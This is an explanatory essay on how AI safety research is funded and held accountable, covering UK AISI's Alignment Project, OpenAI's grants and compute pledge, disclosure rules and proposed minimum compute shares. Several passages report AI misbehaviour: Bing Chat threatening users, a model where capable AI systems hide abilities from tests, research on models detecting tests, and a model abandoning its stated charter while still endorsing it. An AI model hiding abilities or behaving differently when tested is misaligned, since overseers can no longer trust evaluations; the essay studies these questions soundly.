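| Test stops 80% of failures, savings spent on new projects | 20% | 71% |
| Test stops 50% of failures, savings spent on new projects | 20% | 56% |

The test breaks even for the varied portfolio if it stops about 70% of the failures. So unpredictability is an argument only against bad early tests. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates for safety research. The last two rows also assume a good supply of new ideas that each rest on a different assumption.

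The table probably makes the test look better than it is, because a test on current models favours projects that assume future models will resemble them. The projects that pass would therefore tend to share that assumption. But a test can also show that a shared assumption is wrong and free the money for other work, which is roughly what happened with sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind.

Real projects are never fully independent either. Ten teams with ten different theories may all need a developer willing to use their findings.

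### The Alignment Project's rules

UK AISI, part of the British government, opened the fund to applications on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Grants typically ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI later chose this fund to receive its money for blue-sky research, but scientific quality alone was not enough to win a grant.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required proposals to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team likely to deliver. An actionable proposal needed "clear, tangible outputs" and an outline of its "pathways for impact", such as how people would hear about the findings or apply them. Applicants also had to consider the needs of industry or regulators. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass all five criteria, so excellent science couldn't make up for a missing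 pathway to impact.

In practice, this requirement may have been easy to meet. UK AISI told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term impact, and it accepted papers and simulations as deliverables. A theorist could presumably meet the requirement by explaining who would use the theorem and for what. Unlike the AI Safety Fund, UK AISI also welcomed non-technical proposals that fitted its priorities. But when an applicant asked which criteria mattered most, it replied that it was most likely to shortlist sound, novel proposals that clearly showed relevance, feasibility and practical impact.

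The payment terms may affect researchers more than the criteria do. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits for the money, but a small non-profit may struggle. Researchers also have to divide an uncertain project into steps they can report on. If they can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back, unless the researchers have valid reasons. An experiment that refutes the team's idea should still count as finished, since the team can write it up, but a theorist who fails to find a proof is in a weaker position.

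These look like UK AISI's ordinary terms rather than terms based on a considered view of how alignment research works. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a separate programme, the Challenge Fund, that also pays monthly in arrears and asks for "clear pathways to impact". The Alignment Project does allow more time than some schemes, with a recommended length of 6 to 24 months for most projects. By contrast, the Google DeepMind interpretability team aims to find a proxy task after two weeks of exploration.

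UK AISI requires a final report from every project. In what appears to be the earlier version of its guidance, it asked for an evaluation report covering "overall impact", and in the other version it asked for "outcomes" instead. The second wording is more realistic, because few theoretical results will have changed anyone's decisions by the time the grant ends. However, UK AISI still mentions "any required financial and impact assessments" in its answers to applicants, so it may not have entirely given up on assessing impact. In both versions, its staff check whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes.

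UK AISI left publication limits to be settled case by case, depending on who funds the project. This matters for the argument from variety because other researchers can't build on results they never see.

### Who chose the projects

In both versions of the guidance, UK AISI allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications "according to their own criteria". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its gift did not influence the existing selection process and only increased the number of "already-vetted" projects the fund could support.

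The fund had chosen at least one project before OpenAI's support became public. Full applications were due on 15 October 2025, and UK AISI planned to announce its decisions by 19 November. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research institute in Tübingen, announced its grant on 10 February, nine days before OpenAI announced its gift. However, OpenAI may have been in talks with the fund before then.

Neither OpenAI's statement nor UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* identifies which projects, if any, the money added or explains who chose them. OpenAI's assurance also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services already backed the fund when it opened, so the clause allowed two companies with a stake in the results to score proposals, though there is no public record of whether they did.

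The clause could have mattered more in a second round, with OpenAI and Microsoft in the coalition from the start. In February 2026 the British government expected that round to open in the summer, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round rules to compare with the first round's, and researchers who started a new line of work with a first-round grant can't count on this fund to continue it.

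### What the fund bought

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science. It described three of the funded projects. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) described four more in Canada, each with $165,000 for a year and a possible second year. The ELLIS Institute's project brings the number described to eight.

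| Team | Field | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LawZero | AI design | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in readable language |
| Bergemann, Morris and colleagues | Economics | Rules and incentives for AI systems |
| Silverstein and Ganguli | Physics and machine learning | A training method with more predictable results |
| Jin | Game theory | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents |
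| Kong | Statistics | Whether corrective training after release can be trusted |
| Kahn | Physics | How models learn, studied with simulated data whose true structure is known |
| Jiang | Statistics | Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to find |
| ELLIS Institute | Experiments on models | How models detect tests, and how to counteract this |

The eight projects show that the fund supported mathematical work with no immediate product, despite the "actionable" criterion. They can't establish the proportions among all 60, especially since the funders picked most of them as showpieces. Researchers from different disciplines can also share assumptions. The economists and Jin, for instance, probably both need AI systems to behave as though they have fairly stable preferences.

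Two papers from funded projects show how much the results of such projects can differ. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set an AI system's permissions when its abilities and aims are unknown. The system can hide an ability in a test but can't fake one it lacks. If more capable systems have aims closer to ours, the designer can reward demonstrated ability with more freedom, and in the model this works as well as knowing the system's abilities and aims from the start. If more capable systems have worse aims, they would gain by hiding their abilities from a designer who wanted to restrict them, so testing doesn't help and the designer can do no better than give every system the same permissions.

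This is a warning for companies that use tests of a model's abilities to decide how to release it. But Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and hope they will lead to more serious empirical work. A funder would learn little about the value of this theory from an early test on current models. Koh is affiliated with both Google DeepMind and Columbia University, so even independent research in this field can have company ties.

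The other paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tests a practical method that some researchers hope will make models safer. They train models on large numbers of documents about good behaviour before the usual training on example conversations. In this study, the models assigned trading ships to routes, and the documents described a charter of rules for choosing ships. Baines and colleagues then trained the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the training examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter about as often in conversation.

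The documents did help somewhat. When the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, one model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. Baines and colleagues concluded that there was too little public evidence to be confident that the method solves the core difficulties of alignment, and warned that AI companies may use it differently from how they did. A varied portfolio should produce results like this, which check assumptions that many other projects may depend on. This result also arrived within a year of the funding decisions, so letting researchers choose their questions doesn't always mean a long wait.

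### Urgent problems that nobody chooses

Sixty researchers could easily each choose a good question without any of them checking whether developers' safeguards against biological weapons work. Researchers tend to pick questions that suit their training and that journals will publish, and repeating someone else's safety test is dull. They also avoid questions they can't answer without access to a company's systems. Time may also be short. When the fund opened in July 2025, Transformer quoted a statement by UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough" relative to AI development.

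Nobody would be answerable for the gap, because each researcher would have done sound work, the fund would have backed good scientists, and the company would have given its money without promising any results. Nobody can be blamed for choosing the wrong research if it's impossible to predict which research will matter. This objection is serious, and the portfolio calculation doesn't resolve it, because a varied set of projects can still miss the most urgent problem.

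Defenders of free choice can reply that a funder can commission urgent work directly and let researchers choose the rest. OpenAI's own case for exploratory research covers only work outside the companies. This is a good answer when outsiders can do the urgent work. But if the work needs internal models or records, OpenAI's division of labour leaves it to the companies, and the public has to trust them to do it.

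Polanyi argued that scientists hold one another accountable by judging each other's work. Peer review can establish whether a result is sound and original, but reviewers of a single paper have no reason to notice which other questions nobody is studying. Alignment is also a small field, where reviewers and applicants overlap. For example, UK AISI lists Yoshua Bengio among the advisers who guide the fund's research focus, and LawZero, which he founded, won a grant. UK AISI told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account, and nothing suggests that Bengio had a say in LawZero's grant. Still, reviewers in a field this small may share blind spots with the people they review.

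A better reply is to make the funder accountable for the whole portfolio. Researchers would keep their freedom and wouldn't lose support over an honest failure. The funder would have to publish what it supported, which assumptions each project depended on, which of those assumptions had failed, and which urgent questions it had left to others. It would also have to justify how long it was prepared to wait for results. The closest evidence on that is a comparison of long and short grants in biomedicine. UK AISI already collects a final report from every project, so it could publish this account for its first round once the two-year grants end in 2028.

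## The case for placing the duties on the company

UK AISI can publish an account of every project it funds, but only the developers know what they did with the results. They also know how people use their products, which safety studies their staff never released, and how much computing power their safety teams get. If a researcher with a $50,000 grant finds a flaw in a model, only the company can fix it. Some critics therefore want to place the accountability requirements on the company, which also has the money, the data and a financial interest in the result.

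These critics want companies to disclose whom they fund, give outsiders data, publish or register in-house safety studies, and commit a stated share of their resources to safety.

### Disclosing the money

Researchers are now mostly responsible for disclosing funding, and they don't always do it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined an article by 17 authors who wanted AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. The article didn't list five authors' ties to for-profit companies. One of the five was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the other four had co-founded technology companies. A note was later added that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't identify them.

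If every developer published a list of its grants, with the amounts, the terms and any right to review papers, readers wouldn't have to rely on authors' candour. The list would take little work to compile, since the company already knows whom it pays. But it would have missed the five authors above, whose ties were through jobs and ownership. It also wouldn't stop funding from influencing which questions a field studies.

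### OpenAI's mental health grants

The demand for data became prominent in a dispute over a small grant programme. On 1 December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Later that month, in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) accused the company of "grantwashing", meaning giving a little money to research that can't succeed because the company withholds the information researchers need. They noted that the offer came a week after OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that the company wasn't to blame for a teenager's suicide.

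OpenAI (2025) offers grants of between $5,000 and $100,000 each. Matias and Epps compare this with the 2024 median of $642,918 for research project grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health. They argue that good research on mental health harms needs a series of studies, large samples, clinical patients and support for participants at risk. They predict that underfunded studies will be inconclusive, and that other researchers will then have to clear up the confusion.

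In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI says it wants to support independent researchers and foundational work that strengthens both its own safety efforts and the wider field. It asked for clear deliverables, such as datasets, or for insights that could inform its safety work. A panel of internal researchers and experts chose the winners. OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications in under three weeks. The money would have covered 20 projects at the maximum grant size. In January 2026, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to expand the work.

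The objection to the size of the grants is the weaker half of the criticism. Matias and Epps don't say how long either kind of grant lasts, so their comparison is rough. A $60,000 study could also answer some of the questions OpenAI suggested, such as how expressions of distress differ between languages or what people who have been mentally ill find helpful in a chatbot.

The criticism is much stronger when the question is whether chatbots make some people ill. A researcher without the company's records can recruit volunteers and ask them how they use ChatGPT, but they may misremember, and few will have had a crisis. With the records, the researcher could see what the model wrote before a crisis and check whether such conversations became rarer after an update. OpenAI's terms cover budgets, eligibility and outputs but don't offer access to records. Matias and Epps believe that a well-designed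 programme could provide this access while protecting users' privacy. They add that European regulators were still deciding whether EU law would require it.

They also describe a problem that more money wouldn't solve. In their own research, grieving families who blamed technology companies refused to talk to scientists funded by those companies. A company's grant can therefore pay for some evidence while preventing scientists from getting other evidence.

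Matias and Epps accept that nobody can yet say whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths. They want AI companies to commit 3–5% of their annual research budgets to independent safety science, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson. The Human Genome Project set a precedent by reserving that share of its research budget for independent work on ethical, legal and social questions. Scientists like Matias and Epps would benefit from such a fund, but this doesn't weaken their point about the records.

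### Studies that stay inside the company

In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on the technical and organisational choices behind them. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had little to gain from publishing an account of its own mistakes.

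Suppose a developer runs ten safety studies, gets alarming results from two, and publishes only the other eight. An outsider sees eight reassuring studies. If the developer had to enter each study in a public register before starting it, the outsider would see that two results were missing and could ask about them. Clinical trial registers work on this principle.

A register suits planned tests, such as checking whether a new model helps people make weapons. It is less suited to exploratory work, such as steering Claude Sonnet 4.5, because having to register every idea might discourage people from trying new ones. A company could register its formal tests and publish a yearly summary of its exploratory work.

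A register also wouldn't guarantee an honest write-up. Matias and Epps cite a ruling by the D.C. Superior Court that Meta's leaders had pressed internal researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". An outsider would need access to the underlying records to detect that.

Developers have begun voluntarily reporting more. In September 2026 OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI systems and disclosed six cases, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. In Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, co-founder Daniela Amodei promises an annual account of the company's progress against its charter and writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work".

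These reports are useful, but the company chooses what goes into them and can stop publishing them. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) concludes that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight. Anthropic seems to accept this in part. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

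### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known commitment to devote a stated share of resources to safety. In July 2023 the company set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the same four years.

In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Leike had run the team, so he was in a position to know whether it was short of computing power.

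The pledge was hard to check because it was ambiguous. OpenAI might have meant to devote a fifth of its 2023 chips to the problem for all four years, or to give the team that amount of computing in total over the period. The words "to date" also tied the amount to OpenAI's 2023 computing, so the company could have kept its promise while the team's share shrank. If OpenAI's computing had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

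A better pledge would have defined the total and the period and required the company to publish what it spent. Outsiders would then have learned of a shortfall from the company's own figures instead of from departing staff.

### Proposals for a minimum share

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government require the companies with the most advanced systems to reserve minimum shares of their computing for certain uses. These companies might have to use at least 70% to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so the proposal is mainly a way of slowing development. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating computing to outside nonprofits.

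The group expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because much work mixes the two and the company knows far more about it than they do. So it proposes enforcing publication instead. The company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on its safety allocation, and nearly all the code. If it used the allocation to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors with access to the full records would rule on requests to keep details secret.

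The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent it all on capabilities. The government would raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work. The group acknowledges that a company that has to publish its code may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to the systems people worry about.

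Other proposals differ in what they take a share of.

| Source | Share | Of what | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Computing secured by July 2023, over four years | An in-house team |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third | AI research and development budgets | Work on safety and ethical use |
| Matias and Epps, 2025 | 3–5% | Annual research budgets | Independent scientists |
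| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5%, rising to perhaps 25% | All computing | In-house teams that publish, or outside nonprofits |

The smallest figure may be more ambitious than a larger one. A developer could meet a 25% minimum entirely with its own staff, whereas 3–5% of a large company's research budget would be a huge sum for independent scientists.

Any minimum requires someone to track how the company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its chip hours and other details, classify it and publish the totals. They argue that this basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. With stronger auditing, they think the error could stay around 6% even during a slowdown. An error of that size would matter little for a rule about most of a company's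 computing. But if it means six percentage points of the total, it would be larger than a 5% safety minimum.

### What counts as safety research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in one week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety. For research carried out by AI agents, the figure was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation among the work counted as safety. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic called the figures conservative because it had counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

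That choice can change the result a lot. A hypothetical developer has 100 units of computing and uses 60 for research and development and 40 to serve customers. Of the 60 units, 3.6 go to research that is clearly about safety. That is 6%, the same share as at Anthropic; the other numbers are invented. Another 6 units go to research that serves safety and capability equally, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably. Of the 40 units for customers, 2.4 go to screening their conversations for misuse.

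| What the developer counts as safety research | Units | Share of research computing | Share of all computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear safety research only | 3.6 | 6% | 3.6% |
| Plus half the mixed work | 6.6 | 11% | 6.6% |
| Plus all the mixed work | 9.6 | 16% | 9.6% |
| Plus screening, reclassified as research | 12 | 19% | 12% |

Depending on the definition it uses, the developer can report a figure between 3.6% and 19% without reallocating any compute. It would fail a 5% minimum under the strictest definition but pass under the next strictest. Comparisons between companies therefore mean little unless the companies share a definition, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method. A company's own trend is more informative, provided its definition stays the same.

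Readers can also easily lose track of what the percentage refers to. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went towards "safety monitoring". The other reports give the share of research computing that went to safety work in general.

### Gan's model of who should pay

Giving safety research a larger share of compute leaves less for customers or for capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled which of the two should be reduced, and how much the larger safety share might lower the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI.

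The model covers the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A single developer uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. A regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe without delaying any stage of progress by more than 12 months. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months.

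Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the risk at any moment is multiplied by e⁻ˢ, so knowledge gained early reduces all later risk. The speed of learning depends on the safety share, s:

speed = ½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)

The speed of learning is 1 when the developer dedicates 5% of its computing to it. Half of that learning comes from studying models the developer has already released, which needs no dedicated computing. The other half has diminishing returns to dedicated computing, so doubling the share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

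If customers give up all the computing and the shares stay constant, the developer can devote 14.8% of its computing to safety. Learning is then about 36% faster, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If the developer instead starts with more than a third of its computing in safety and reduces this to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the probability falls to 51%. Customers lose less from early safety work because models are weaker and computing is scarcer then, and the early work protects against nearly all of the danger.

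Gan also starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, which the same policy cuts to 14%. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, where H is the risk added up over the whole period. The two results are equivalent because the policy cuts H by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan says the results follow from such judgments and don't estimate the real risk. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which assumes that safety research works fairly well. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its computing power, and that the danger ends once the most capable AI has arrived. If the danger instead continues at full strength in the model, a constant safety share of about 14.5%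 lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

Whether computing for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens to the chips that capability research no longer needs. If those chips can serve customers straight away, slowing capability research delays that service, so customers should give up computing now. If the chips would sit idle, capability research should give up some computing too. In either case, if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing, slowing it sacrifices less than taking computing from customers.

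Gan compares this with Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing. At most 27% of the company's computing spending in the first half of 2026 was for paying customers, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. Gan concludes from these accounts that extra safety research should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

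### Effort and effect

In Gan's model, more computing for safety always produces more safety knowledge, which always lowers the risk. The computing that a company actually devotes to safety may do neither. Gan measures knowledge by how much it reduces risk, and says that testing the model would require measuring how much particular safety work reduces risk. Paper counts and benchmark scores wouldn't be enough.

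The DeepMind and Anthropic experiments show that more computing doesn't always produce better results, since in both a method that needs little computing did at least as well as sparse autoencoders, which need a large amount of training. A developer required to devote a minimum share of its computing to safety research would get credit for training sparse autoencoders but almost none for using the other methods. The requirement could also encourage waste, since the easiest way to meet it is to run larger experiments. According to Business Today, Anthropic warns that computing is an imperfect measure of investment in safety because some safety research depends more on human expertise.

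The share of spending that goes to safety research can still reveal neglect. Some safety research needs a lot of computing, and a team without it can't do that work, as Leike complained. The figure is also harder to fake than a claim of impact, if auditors can see the logs. But a company that reports its share should also report which decisions the research changed, and only the company has the records to show that.

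### What the law requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar aims but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

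The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Article 55 also requires them to document and report serious incidents, although LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code comes closest to a duty to support safety research. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models and to give the staff responsible for managing severe risks adequate resources, including computing, though the code doesn't set a minimum amount.

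These rules require developers to assess particular models and report the results. None of the three requires them to fund safety research, spend a minimum share on it, or register their studies. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models, doesn't reserve computing power for safety research either.

Casper and colleagues think transparency rules should come first. They argue that governments shouldn't wait for strong evidence of harm before requiring companies to disclose information, because that information would reveal the harm. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) also calls on developers to publish information about how far they have automated their own research.

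### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have a reasonable case for keeping some safety research secret. An experiment on an unreleased model may reveal how the company built it, and competitors at home and in China would read the paper. For this reason, the AI Futures Project would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's design. Companies have a much weaker case for withholding a study's existence, question or main result, since these rarely reveal how to build anything.

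Security can justify withholding more. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons may itself contain useful instructions, and the Frontier Model Forum held back its benchmark on bacterial threats for this reason. Conversations about suicide are too sensitive to release freely. In both cases, a company could let vetted outsiders examine the material without publishing it. Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators suggests such access is practical, although the company would decide who gets it unless a regulator did.

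Publishing a list of grants costs little, but a 25% minimum share of computing for safety could be very expensive for a company that already has more customers than it can serve. Anthropic says in its registration statement, as quoted by Gan, that demand for computing has historically exceeded capacity and that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". It would therefore need new accounting records before anyone could audit a minimum share. Its estimate for July relied on best-effort labels. This is a reason to begin with reporting and a low minimum, as the AI Futures Project suggests.

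Ghaffary reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own. Yet in its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI writes that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine safeguards and accountability mechanisms. If OpenAI holds to that, it has little basis for objecting in principle to a legal duty to publish its safety studies or account for its safety spending. It could still dispute the details, which matter a great deal, as the 20% pledge shows.

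## Does company money change which questions are studied?

A public list of a company's grants would show whom it paid, but not what those people would have studied without the money. If a company funds ten studies of jailbreaks and the researchers were going to study jailbreaks anyway, the field gets more jailbreak research and nobody has changed topic. If they would otherwise have studied emotional dependence on chatbots, the field has also lost that research.

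Researchers have therefore approached the question indirectly. Some have documented how companies steer science, and others have counted AI papers by employer or funder. The best data come from medicine, where reviewers have compared thousands of trials.

### How companies can influence research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can affect research on their own products, mostly without fraud. It is an argument by critics of the industry and draws heavily on examples from social media, tobacco and oil.

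The simplest method is to bury internal research. In the late 1970s Exxon's scientists produced good evidence of climate change, and the company kept it quiet. A technology company is even more likely to learn of harm early, because its products record what users do. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on the risks its virtual reality products posed to children. They also reported that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions of data would have been to protect children's privacy. If the employees are right about the lawyers, the advice stopped researchers from studying some questions in the first place.

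Companies can also publish selectively. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, and they doubt that these bans were the first measure the company tried. Companies can also design studies in ways that favor them. Meta's researchers used a looser standard of statistical significance when testing for benefits to well-being than Meta and academics used when testing for possible harms in their 2020 election research.

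Companies influence outside researchers by choosing whom to fund. They may also fund work on causes of a harm other than their own products, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Coca-Cola paid for research on inactivity and obesity, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so the asbestos research could be sound and still serve the tobacco companies.

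It is hard to tell from its topic alone whether a study is a distraction. OpenAI suggested that applicants for its mental health grants study how expressions of distress differ between languages, which is a question about users more than about ChatGPT. But the answer could help OpenAI make ChatGPT respond better to people in distress.

Access to data also affects which questions are studied, even when a company provides no funding. Social media companies have given researchers some data on what users post and share, but little on what their algorithms show to users, so researchers study users. OpenAI's safety fellows face a similar limit on data access.

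### Industrial selection

A funder can shift a field without changing what any researcher does, by supporting people whose work already suits the funder. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) named this effect and traced it in the history of heart drugs.

In the late 1970s, cardiologists believed that irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so drugs that suppressed them might save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also make the heartbeat worse. Lown's group tested the drugs by counting deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks.

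Drug companies funded the second kind of study. The researchers they paid published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels of the US drug regulator, and their measure gradually became the standard one. When one of these researchers, Winkle, found possible deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled the contracts. In 1989 a large trial reported that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. The drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people by then, perhaps many more.

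Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after working with the companies. Holman and Bruner accept that the researchers had conflicts of interest but don't think these were the main cause. Researchers used suppression of irregular beats as a proxy for survival, and the companies had made those who believed in that proxy unusually productive.

In a hypothetical example, 100 researchers each write one paper a year on whether AI companions harm their users. Half run hour-long tests, and the other half follow users for months. Harm takes time to appear, so 20% of the short tests find it, compared with 60% of the long studies. In total, 40 of the 100 papers report harm.

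A company now gives every researcher who runs short tests enough money to write two papers a year. No researcher changes their methods or views. The field produces 150 papers, and 50 of them report harm, so the share reporting harm falls from 40% to 33%.

Researchers eventually retire, and newcomers learn their methods from the people who publish. If newcomers adopt each method in proportion to the number of papers that use it, and the company keeps paying, the shift continues:

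| Stage | Researchers who run short tests | Papers based on short tests | Papers that report harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the funding | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| First generation with funding | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Second generation | 67% | 80% | 28% |
| Third generation | 80% | 89% | 24% |

At first the money adds evidence of harm, raising the number of papers that report it from 40 to 50. A careful reviewer who separated the two methods would still find rates of 20% and 60%, but someone who counts papers, such as a busy official who wants to know what most studies find, would be misled. The later stages do more lasting damage, because by the third generation only 20 people still know how to run the long studies.

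Holman and Bruner tested the idea with a more elaborate simulation of 20 researchers comparing two treatments. The better one worked 50% of the time and the worse one 45%, but each researcher measured success slightly differently, which could make either treatment look better than it was. A company gave extra resources to the researchers whose methods favored the worse treatment. The simulated researchers updated their beliefs rationally on the evidence, and the funding did not affect how they reasoned. Even so, the more the company spent, the less likely the group was to settle on the better treatment.

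When all the researchers measured success in the same way, the company had no basis for selecting among them, and its money had no such effect. This complicates the argument that outside researchers should pursue a wide variety of approaches, because variety protects a field against a shared mistake but also gives a funder more approaches to choose from.

Holman and Bruner then added a public funder to their simulation. When the funder supported the most productive researchers, it made matters worse, because company money had already made its recipients more productive. Public money helped when the funder ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. This is a concern for a scheme like UK AISI's Alignment Project, which required a team likely to deliver. A team could look more likely to deliver because a company had paid for its earlier papers. Holman and Bruner chose the simulation's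 numbers, so it shows only that this can happen.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018), another study that models how industry influences science, points out that the selected researchers may use equally good methods but work on different questions. This form of selection is the most relevant to AI safety. A company could fund excellent interpretability research for years, and every paper could be correct, while hardly anyone studied how its chatbot affects lonely people.

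### What AI companies and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six leading American universities. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, then used an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they counted part of the paper toward each one.

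Companies devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. But they increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, and largely left research on ethics and bias to universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words connected with risks in everyday use. Such words appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. They conclude that companies severely neglect these risks and that commercial incentives are partly responsible. The individual topics give a more mixed picture:

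| Topic | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
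| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |

The gap comes from misinformation, medicine and finance. The remaining topics make up about 2.9% of company papers and 2.2% of university papers. Companies are slightly ahead there because of their work on factual and coding errors, which annoy customers. When that topic is also excluded, the shares are almost equal, at 1.3% and 1.4%.

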